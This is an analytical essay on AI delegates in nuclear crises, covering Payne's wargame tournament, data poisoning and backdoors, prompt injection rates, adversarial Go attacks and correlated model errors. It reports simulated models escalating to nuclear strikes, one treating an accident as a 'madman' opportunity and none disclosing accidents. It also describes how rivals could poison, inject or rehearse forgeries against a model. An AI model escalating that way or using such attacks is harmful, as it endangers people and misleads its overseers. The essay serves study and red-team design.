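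In one deadline game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. It noted that GPT-5.2 hadn't followed through on a recent nuclear threat and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude also wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but it forecast only a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game about a government's survival. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on turn 19, reasoning that it feared Gemini's nuclear superiority, but GPT-5.2 ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes.

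Payne describes GPT-5.2 as turning its reputation into a weapon, though he allows that this may not have been intentional. The record of turn 19 supports that doubt, because GPT-5.2 signaled the same nuclear strikes that it chose. Gemini couldn't benefit from this because the rules kept signals hidden until both sides had moved. GPT-5.2 may have preferred restraint as long as it had another turn in which to recover. In another game, it reasoned on the final turn that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. A delegate can therefore be badly surprised by a rival that never planned to deceive it.

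Gemini's underlying mistake was to treat a long record of restraint as strong evidence about the end of the game. Suppose a rival is either peaceful or waiting until the deadline to strike, and both types would hold back for the first 18 turns. The odds that it is waiting are then

odds after 18 turns = odds at the start × (1/1)¹⁸ = odds at the start

The 18 quiet turns are not evidence of which type of rival Gemini faces. They would be evidence only if a waiting rival were likely to reveal itself earlier.

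The reversal in GPT-5.2's results is based on 12 games. If deadlines made no difference and every game were equally easy to win, all six of its wins would fall among the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne also couldn't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that all options must be considered. This wording could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive with or without a deadline.

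### Forecast errors and projection

Payne measured how far each forecast was from the rival's actual move, in points on the hidden scale.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | Rival 200 or more points above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means rivals were more aggressive than the model expected. GPT-5.2 was too optimistic about its opponents, and Gemini was too suspicious. The points are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Eighty-five points is more than the distance from economic sanctions to all-out conventional war, but less than the single step from threatening to use nuclear weapons to using one on the battlefield.

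Claude had the best average but lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2. If a delegate correctly forecasts a hundred quiet days but misses the attack, its excellent record is useless to its government.

The forecasts also left out less likely moves, because each model had to name the one move it thought most likely and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If Gemini had thought there was a 40% chance of a conventional offensive and a 25% chance of a nuclear strike, it would have had to name the offensive. Its forecast would then have omitted the nuclear strike, even though a 25% chance of one should change what a country does.

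Some errors came from projection, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. GPT-5.2 valued consistency, so when Claude kept going further than it had signaled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and didn't consider that it might be deliberate. A rival who knows that a delegate projects can study the delegate's own behavior to work out what it will fail to imagine.

GPT-5.2 also issued 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often did less than it had threatened. Its opponents learned to discount these threats, much as Orland would learn to ignore the weekend exercises.

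### Accidents that looked deliberate

Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider telling the rival when an escalation was accidental, but none did. At one point, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had created a "madman" opportunity, because Claude might now think GPT-5.2 was unpredictable.

The rival models treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the same mistake that people make about their enemies. This criticism is partly unfair, because Claude exceeded its signals in 70% of its mid-range actions, while accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level choices. A rival that read Claude's latest escalation as deliberate would usually have been right. The stronger criticism is that none of the models checked whether an escalation was accidental. In a real crisis, the state that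 had the accident would have good reason to explain it, and the other side would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Full nuclear war broke out three times, and two of these cases are commonly attributed to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and the battlefield strikes described above in the other, but the software's accident rule raised each choice to an attack on cities. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war. It did so on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides were told the enemy was about to strike.

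*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on the tournament, points out that accidents could only make things worse. It also objects that both games ended immediately, so nobody could learn how either side would have handled the mistake. Payne states the cause correctly but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach full nuclear war, which its choices don't show. Press accounts added to the confusion. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* took the 86% of games with an accident to mean that the models had chosen to exceed their own reasoning.

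### What the 95% figure means

King's College London announced that the models chose nuclear signalling in 95% of crises. Axios and Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* give the same figure for nuclear use. Both figures are in Payne's main text, but they measure different things. At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did in 20 (95%). At least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 20 games (95%).

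The appendices don't count the games separately, but the second figure fits the main text, which describes one game that never went beyond nuclear signalling. The appendices show that the label is too broad, because it covers every option from a single battlefield strike upwards, including two that are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat without the full consequences of nuclear war. If these occurred in separate games where no nuclear weapon was used, the number of games with actual nuclear use would fall to 17, or 81%. Accidents may also have pushed some choices past the label's threshold. The press figure therefore matches Payne's published count but overstates how firmly he established that the models chose to use nuclear weapons.

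Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like these provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. That limits what can be learned from the tournament about nuclear strategy, but someone assessing a delegate needs to know how models behave. Even for that purpose, Payne had no human players for comparison, and newer models may behave differently.

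### Poisoned training data

A rival can also interfere with a delegate long before a crisis. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material there, or in a smaller data set used for later training, to change what the model learns. The usual goal is a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

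*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly the same, at a few hundred, as models and their training data grew. The team trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so an attacker had to control a far smaller share of it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

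The result is worrying, but the models were small by current standards, and the main backdoor only made them produce gibberish. Teaching a delegate to underestimate one country's army while still behaving sensibly about everything else may take much more than a few hundred web pages.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a fault closer to what a rival would want, in which poisoned models misclassify computer security alerts. A crisis delegate with a similar fault could keep watching the border but fail to report one particular kind of threat.

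Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. The 3/n rule for estimating an error rate holds only if the test cases resemble those the delegate will handle in use. The attacker decides when the trigger will appear, and three thousand correct answers without it provide almost no evidence of how the delegate will respond to it.

States also shape training data without planting backdoors. Panda and Reddie note that governments' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat has to be believable to deter anyone. The private discussions in which officials doubt those threats rarely become public, so models learn mainly from the exaggerated threats. Panda and Reddie encourage strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models will learn from it. A hostile government could also publish text meant to mislead those models.

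### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a document or message, and the model that reads it treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it analyzes in the same stream of tokens. Developers train models to keep the two apart, but the basic design doesn't guarantee that they will. A human analyst who found a line in a captured document telling her to ignore tank movements would take it as a reason to look at them more closely.

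Developers now publish some attack success rates in system cards, their reports on how a new model performed in testing. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the rates varied widely by setting. In a restricted coding task, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning off and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

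If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attackers would have succeeded about 98% of the time within just 20 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

They did worse than that over 200 attempts, so some cases must have resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way easily. This helps a defender who can find the weak cases first, but an attacker who can practise will also learn which cases to target. None of these tests involved a crisis delegate, and a system that reads only its own government's documents is much harder to reach. But without foreign broadcasts, diplomatic notes or intercepted messages, it wouldn't be much use in a crisis.

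### Altered images

Image recognition software can fail on pictures that look ordinary to a person. The software turns millions of pixels into a score for each possible label. A tiny change to one pixel barely affects the scores, but many tiny changes chosen together can change the label. Physical objects can cause the same errors. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT made a 3D-printed turtle that a leading classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

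Cruder tricks can work too. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how American marines tried to sneak up on a robot trained to detect people. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Any human sentry would have noticed the two under the box, but the robot's training examples had consisted of people walking.

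A real attacker would have to fool the software in changing weather and light, often without knowing which sensor was in use. Using several kinds of sensor helps the defender, since paint that confuses a camera has little effect on radar. But the defender loses this protection if a single model combines all the readings and an attacker can get a hidden instruction to it.

### A blind spot in a very strong program

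Research on the board game Go suggests that even strong systems can have such faults. Computer programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and KataGo is among the strongest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opposing programs solely to defeat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

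Human amateurs could beat the attacking programs at Go, but the programs beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones around an enemy group, and the opponent slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo usually detects the danger too late and loses the whole ring, though a reasonably good amateur would see the threat and save the stones.

People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers hadn't trained against. A rival may therefore not need an exact copy of a crisis delegate to find its blind spots.

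In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the fault in three ways. They trained a program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack, trained it over many rounds against attackers that kept adapting, and tried a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring.

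This weakness should be easy to fix in Go, where the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise millions of games against an opponent trying to beat it. A crisis has none of these advantages. However, KataGo played alone, and a human observer could have noticed the ring and intervened. Someone supervising a crisis delegate might do the same if there were time and the danger were as visible.

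The example also shows why a high average score is weak evidence of safety against an enemy. KataGo's results against the best human players did not predict how often it would lose to a bad player who had studied it.

### False footage in May 2025

Much of the false material a delegate would meet in a crisis isn't aimed at machines. When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, misleading videos spread quickly, and many people asked chatbots whether they were real. AFP reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. It also described footage of a burning building in Nepal as probably showing Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

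Nur Khan is next to Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. A delegate that believed a strike had happened there would have good reason to think the war had entered a new phase. Fooling Grok took no technical skill, because it only required attaching a false description to an old video.

The chatbot was answering the public on social media and wasn't built to verify footage. A military system could compare the video with satellite images or ask the airbase. People were also fooled during the same fighting, when several Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. The episode shows that asking a chatbot isn't an independent check, but it gives no reason to think that chatbots are easier to fool than journalists.

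### People are deceived as well

Governments have long deceived one another. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up its reservists and held exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel mobilised in May at considerable expense, and no attack came. When Egypt massed its forces again in October, Israeli intelligence officers thought it was another exercise until it was almost too late. Gemini later made much the same mistake with GPT-5.2.

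People can also misread behaviour that nobody meant as a deception. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, describes how Soviet planners studied NATO's Cold War exercises and became convinced that a real war in Europe would quickly turn nuclear, because NATO regularly practised using tactical nuclear weapons. Soviet exercises crossed the nuclear threshold at the same point as NATO's, usually within two days. Some American analysts saw this and still persuaded themselves that the Soviet Union wouldn't cross it in a real war.

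A machine even has some advantages over a human here. A foreign intelligence service can't bribe it, blackmail it or exploit its loneliness. It can compare a video with a vast archive in seconds, and it doesn't get bored when a rival repeats the same exercise. So the fact that a rival can deceive a delegate isn't enough reason to reject it.

The difference lies mainly in how cheaply a rival can rehearse. Egypt couldn't practise on a copy of Israel's intelligence chief. If Orland's delegate runs on a commercial model, Tesk can rent the same model and try thousands of forged reports on it. Suppose each forgery has a 1% chance of working. Against a person, Tesk gets one try and a 1% chance. With 500 private rehearsals, the chance of finding at least one that works is

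1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Tesk would then send only that one.

Tesk's rehearsal might not match the real system, because Orland's delegate will have secret instructions, classified sources and perhaps extra training. A forgery that works on the public model may therefore fail on the delegate. If it carries over half the time, Tesk still has about a 50% chance of success. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that states will highly value intelligence about how their rivals use AI, and stealing the delegate's instructions would make Tesk's rehearsal more realistic. Updating the delegate frequently would help Orland, since each update might break a deception that Tesk had prepared, but it would also undo much of Orland's own testing.

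A deception that works on a model is also easier to repeat. An officer who has been fooled once is wary afterwards and warns her colleagues, but a model usually doesn't learn from an incident until its developers change something. Until then, the same trick may work on every copy, perhaps even on copies used by both sides of a crisis. The repairs to the Go programs suggest that a fix may block one version of a trick and leave many others.

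Interference is also often easier to hide. Moving an army involves thousands of people, any of whom might talk, while a poisoned document can sit unnoticed among billions of others. But if a machine's operators keep a complete record of its inputs, investigators can rerun the case and find which document changed the answer, which they can't do with a general's memory.

Orland can rehearse too, by attacking its own delegate thousands of times before Tesk does, whereas no president would agree to sit through thousands of simulated crises. Whether this cancels the attacker's advantage depends on who searches harder and on whether Orland can fix the faults it finds. In the Go experiments so far, the attacker has had the advantage.

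Believing that a deception will work can be dangerous for the deceiver. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, found that overconfidence in secret ways of hacking a rival's nuclear command encouraged players to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Players who knew that their own command was vulnerable were also drawn towards automating it or delegating authority in advance. The games didn't test tricks against AI delegates, but overconfidence in those tricks could plausibly encourage aggression too. Tesk might attack because its forgery worked in 490 of 500 rehearsals, without knowing that Orland had switched models the week before.

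### What a red team should measure

A red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, should first report how much effort it took to deceive the delegate. A single success rate hides this, as the prompt injection figures show. The team should record how often it succeeded within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and what the attempts cost. If it never succeeds, the result shows only that the delegate withstood that much effort from those people.

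The team's starting knowledge matters just as much. One group could get only the public version of the model, while another also gets the delegate's instructions and a sample of its sources. If the first group's forgeries work on the real delegate, secrecy isn't protecting it. If only the second group succeeds, guarding the instructions is very important. A third group should plant backdoors in test copies, without telling the defenders what the triggers are, to see whether the defenders' checks can detect the backdoors.

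Each test of deception should continue until the delegate makes a decision, because persuading it that a truck is a bus matters little if it would have made the same recommendation anyway. The team should measure how far the false material changed the delegate's beliefs and how often that change led it to recommend or take a harmful action.

Testing whether a rival can deceive a delegate with staged behaviour requires long games. The rival could hold back for 18 turns in every game, then attack in half of them and stay peaceful in the rest. Only some of the games would have a deadline. The delegate should give a probability for every possible move, so that it reports a 25% chance of a nuclear strike even when another move is more likely. If the rival was about to lose, a good delegate's estimate of an attack would rise as the deadline approached. Officials should play the same games, because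 otherwise nobody can tell whether the delegate is easier to deceive than the people it would replace.

The exercise must also include honest rivals. A delegate could resist every deception by trusting nobody, but it would then reject sincere apologies for accidents and sincere offers to withdraw. The team should count these false suspicions as well as the successful deceptions. Payne's accidents would be a useful test if the rival sometimes explained them truthfully and sometimes used the same explanation as cover for an attack.

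The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying how AI advice could change a nuclear crisis. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. An exercise can change policy only if those in charge will accept a bad result. For an AI delegate, accepting a bad result means delaying its use until the developers have fixed the fault the exercise exposed and a new team, free to invent its own attacks, has tried to break the fixed version.

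## Shared errors when rivals use similar models

If Orland and Tesk build their delegates on similar models, both delegates are more likely to misread the same event, even if nobody deceives them. This matters because a rival that sees the situation correctly can sometimes stop a mistake from becoming a war. When Orland mistakenly puts its guns on alert, a well-informed Tesk can telephone to ask why. But if Tesk's delegate has made the same mistake about Orland, it may put Tesk's guns on alert instead.

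### Algorithmic monoculture

Organisations that make decisions with the same algorithm share its errors, much as farms that plant the same variety of wheat are vulnerable to the same disease. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described this danger as algorithmic monoculture. Each organisation may be right that the shared algorithm is its best option, yet everyone can end up worse off than if the organisations had used less accurate judges who erred independently. For example, if every employer uses the same program, an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. Governments have a similar incentive to choose the same models, since each wants the most accurate delegate and only a few companies build the best ones.

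Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how a gap in shared data can make every model fail at once. Suppose that one border incident in 1,000 is of some rare and harmless kind, and that a developer trains a delegate on 1,000 past incidents. The chance that none of them is of the rare kind is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If Orland's and Tesk's developers used the same collection of incidents, there would be a 37% chance that neither delegate had seen the rare kind. Collecting incidents separately would lower that chance to about 14% (0.37²). A delegate that hadn't seen the rare kind could still be very accurate overall, and retraining it on the same incidents wouldn't help, because they contain no example of that kind. Language models learn from far more material, but none of it includes a truly new kind of crisis.

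### Why separately built models err alike

Developers train their models on much the same web pages and books, so the models can pick up the same false ideas. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a narrow example, in which four models made mistakes about the features of 300 writing systems. Even after a correction for how common each feature is, the models wrongly attributed features in nearly the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The paper's explanation is the text the models have in common, but similar training methods could also explain the pattern.

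Those methods are a plausible cause in their own right, because training a model to give answers that people prefer also narrows what it says. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had models review books that readers had already reviewed. The readers' average verdicts ranged from very negative to very positive, while those of Meta's Llama-2-chat were overwhelmingly positive. Several other models narrowed in similar directions, and changing the sampling settings or the prompts didn't fix the problem. If companies reward the same sort of answer, their models can become alike even when the original training text differs.

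A developer can also train a new model on an older one's answers, a technique called distillation, and the new model may inherit the older one's mistakes. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done this with OpenAI's models. Copying may also explain a result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). A model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller American company, both got about 22% of the questions in a large test wrong, and on 99.9% of those they chose the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, and nobody has shown that one derives from the other.

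### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. One of their data sets came from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

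Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy (a typical difference between models) was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. So two governments that each buy the best model available may get more similar errors than two that buy mediocre ones.

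This measure covers only the cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how common those cases are. Two excellent models might give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, but hardly ever both be wrong. The multiple-choice format can also make models look more alike than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. A model's habit of picking "B" when unsure is no evidence of how it would interpret a troop movement.

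### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Suppose two models each get 2% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 20% of the time, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2). But the true figure, even if the models have nothing in common, is

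½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² ≈ 7.2%

Task difficulty alone has produced an error correlation of about 0.2. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a raw correlation of 0.90 among one group of models over 62 tasks. Because difficulty could account for some of that correlation, the paper also includes a further analysis that controls for it.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any claim of monoculture depends on what the researcher would expect from independent models. They are hardly hostile outsiders, since Raghavan helped introduce the idea in 2021 and Nikhil Garg worked on Kim's study. They went back to the same two leaderboards with a standard method from exam research, in which

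chance of a right answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

Their next experiment points the other way. When they ran the method on OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any correlation, although models from one company probably have a lot in common. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared only when they added models from other companies. This is because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the pool shares a weakness, the method counts the questions affected by it as hard and misses the correlation. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models do share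 some errors because of who built them, but they can't tell whether the Helm models do.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation, so more data alone can't settle the dispute. Researchers have to decide which kinds of agreement they would expect anyway.

When both delegates are wrong, the risk of war is the same whatever the cause. Orland and Tesk are in as much danger if an event is so confusing that any model would misread it as they are if their models learned from the same false article. But the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. A different model should help if the errors come from shared components, but if the event is hard to interpret, a different model will probably fail too, and so may a human officer.

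### Forecasting the same things wrongly

A delegate has to predict events, which a quiz doesn't test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen was an error of +0.7. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at about 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, but excluding 154 suspicious questions barely changed the result.

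Spiro describes the three models as in effect a single oracle with noise. The figure of 0.77 doesn't establish that, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which pushes them together even if the forecasts are unrelated. Imagine two people who make up forecasts independently, averaging 50% and typically straying 20 points from it, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would correlate at

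0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

These two people's errors are more alike than the models' were, even though the two share only ignorance. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters that Spiro compares with 0.77 comes from an earlier paper, not from the people who answered these questions. Their errors might also have been highly correlated if measured in the same way.

All three models leaned towards yes, overestimating the chance of the event by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. A delegate with this lean would overestimate the chance of an attack if asked "Will Tesk attack?", but would overestimate the chance of continued peace if asked "Will the ceasefire hold?".

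The models also seemed to err on the same topics as people. Spiro sorted questions into five topics and, for those that closed before ChatGPT's release, compared the models' average bias on each topic with that of Metaculus users. The two correlated at 0.87. On 90 geopolitical questions, the models overestimated by 7.4 points and the users by 6.8. But the correlation rests on only five data points, and one this strong would arise by chance about one time in 20. For the 60 questions that closed after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. The study also has a single author and used models that are now old. If the resemblance is real, it fits the view that models learn many of their biases from human writing, and it means that rival leaders already share some of the errors their delegates would share.

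### Newer models, and Chinese ones

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers more recent models and has them judge which of two answers is better, where each choice is either right or wrong. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Using models from different leading companies therefore added almost no independence. Six leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

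A leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, correlated at just 0.07. China's best-known models are mostly open-weight, so American and Chinese delegates might share few errors for now. But the correlation could rise as open-weight models catch up, because the open-weight judges were less accurate and Kim's results suggest that models grow more alike as they improve.

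Small models show less separation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. With n estimates and an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

so 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. The pool included Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the shared errors weren't confined to American models. But 0.59 is an average over the whole pool, and the correlation between American and Chinese models could be higher or lower.

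No public figure seems to exist for how often leading American and Chinese models misread the same crisis. The nuclear benchmark by Jensen's team would be a good starting point for estimating one, since four American and four Chinese models answered the same prompts. It has no answer key, so it could measure only how often the models agree. A model's nationality was a poor guide to its consistency on the benchmark, since the Chinese model ERNIE came close to Claude and GPT.

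Strong models don't necessarily make the same errors either. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best group of models to answer questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 was the third most accurate by itself, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors had the least in common with the other models' errors.

### What correlation does to the risk

Suppose that an ambiguous event happens and each delegate has a probability p of misreading it. If their errors are independent, both misread it with probability p². The correlation r measures how far the real figure exceeds this:

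r = (P(both err) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Rearranging gives

P(both err) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

P(at least one errs) = 2p − P(both err)

If each delegate misreads 5% of events, then:

| Error correlation | Both err | Exactly one errs | At least one errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| 0.07 | 0.6% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.77 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 6.1% |

At a correlation of 0.77, both delegates misread the same event about 16 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If Orland's delegate has misread an event, there is a 78% chance that Tesk's has too, compared with 5% under independence. But the share of events that at least one delegate misreads falls from 9.75% to 6.1%, because their mistakes overlap more.

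Whether this trade is good depends on what happens after a mistake. Let a be the chance that one side's mistake leads to war when the other side sees the event correctly, and b the chance when both are mistaken. Then the risk of war from each event is

a × P(exactly one errs) + b × P(both err)

Raising the correlation between the two sides' errors replaces two events in which one side errs with one event in which both do. This increases the risk if an error by both sides is more than twice as dangerous as an error by one, and reduces it if it is less than twice as dangerous.

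Correlated errors raise the risk of war when a sound rival can usually keep the other side's mistake from starting one. If a mistake by one side has a 5% chance of starting a war and mistakes by both sides have a 50% chance, the risk per event rises from 0.6% with independent errors to 2.1% at a correlation of 0.77. But if the chance is 50% in either case, the same correlation lowers the risk from 4.9% to 3.0%. Advisers whose governments have hours to talk are probably closer to the first example. Full delegates that can fire within seconds may be closer to the second, where each delegate's error rate matters more than how similar the delegates are.

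The 0.77 in the table is an example, not a figure from Spiro. Spiro's figure describes the sizes of forecast errors, while the formula uses a correlation between yes-or-no errors, and the two measures can differ a lot. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes one way to connect them. Each model has a hidden score for each case and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If two models' hidden scores correlate at 0.77 and each errs 5% of the time, both err on about 2.3% of cases, and their yes-or-no errors correlate at about 0.43. Putting 0.77 directly into the formula would put that 2.3% at 3.9% instead.

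Rival human leaders can also share errors, such as the same hawkish biases. To show that AI delegates built on similar models are worse in this respect, researchers would need evidence that these delegates share more errors than rival leaders do.

### Errors that calm and errors that inflame

A shared error can prevent a fight, but it can also give both sides real evidence of a threat. For example, a solar storm might disrupt radio and satellite navigation one night on both banks of the river between Orland and Tesk. Both delegates have learned from many accounts of wars in which an attacker jammed communications just before crossing a border, so each concludes that the other side is jamming its signals. Each side moves its guns out of their sheds, and its cameras record the other side doing the same, which looks like confirmation. By midnight both governments have real evidence of a hostile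 move, although neither had planned one at sunset.

Now suppose both delegates blame their own faulty equipment. They are still wrong about the same event, but each government sends technicians instead of gunners. If only Orland's delegate suspects an attack, Tesk might reply to the alert by asking whether Orland's radios are down too, and the two sides could work out what happened.

In the earlier calculation, b is high when both delegates suspect an attack and close to zero when both blame their own equipment. A single figure for the correlation between two models does not distinguish these cases, so an assessor needs to count shared errors that would lead to escalation separately from those that would lead to waiting.

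The solar storm case also shows a weakness in the existing measurements. Both delegates tended to blame the other side, so they reached opposite conclusions about who was responsible. Quizzes and forecasting questions put every model in the same position, which can show whether two models give the same wrong answer but not whether they would accuse each other when representing opposing sides.

Shared errors that seem likely to calm a crisis can also escalate it. If both delegates believe that a rival always backs down after a warning shot, each may fire one, expecting the confrontation to be short and safe.

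Similarity between rival models might reduce one kind of error. Models in Payne's tournament sometimes forecast badly because they projected their own thinking onto rivals. A delegate that did this against a copy of itself would often be right, at least if both copies had similar information and orders.

### A model against its copy

Three of Payne's 21 games pitted a model against a copy of itself. *AI Arms and Influence* gives these figures:

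| Model | "Turns to nuclear" | Length of game | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 7 turns | Rising power against declining power |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 40 turns | Test of an alliance |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 9 turns | Race for minerals |

The second column doesn't always show the turn on which someone first used a nuclear weapon. Payne does say that nuclear use began on turn 4 for Claude, but the 6 for GPT-5.2 must mean something else, because neither side in that game went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The figures for Gemini also need care, because a footnote quotes turn 16 of a game that supposedly ended after nine.

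Payne explains the Claude game by arguing that each copy found the other's threats believable and escalated in response. But the GPT-5.2 copies also found each other believable, and their game stayed calm. A simpler possibility is that playing a copy doubles whatever habit the model already has. The alliance scenario, which other pairs also played, offers some support for this. GPT-5.2 and its copy never went beyond signalling. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the game reached the level of a nuclear attack on a military base, and when Claude faced Gemini, it reached threats against cities.

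One game per pair can't establish this. A single calm game can't rule out, at the usual 95% standard, that the pairing stays calm in only 5% of its games. The three models also faced different crises when they played their copies, so the crises may explain why their results differed. The games weren't designed to test shared misreading, since they had no outside event, like the solar storm, that both sides could misinterpret. A better experiment would add such events and play each crisis several hundred times, half with copies and half with different models.

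### Estimating the correlation from outside

Orland can't run Tesk's delegate, but it can test stand-ins. It could start with models Tesk's armed forces are known to buy and open-weight models Tesk could have adapted. Orland would then give each stand-in the kind of orders, language and sources that Tesk probably uses.

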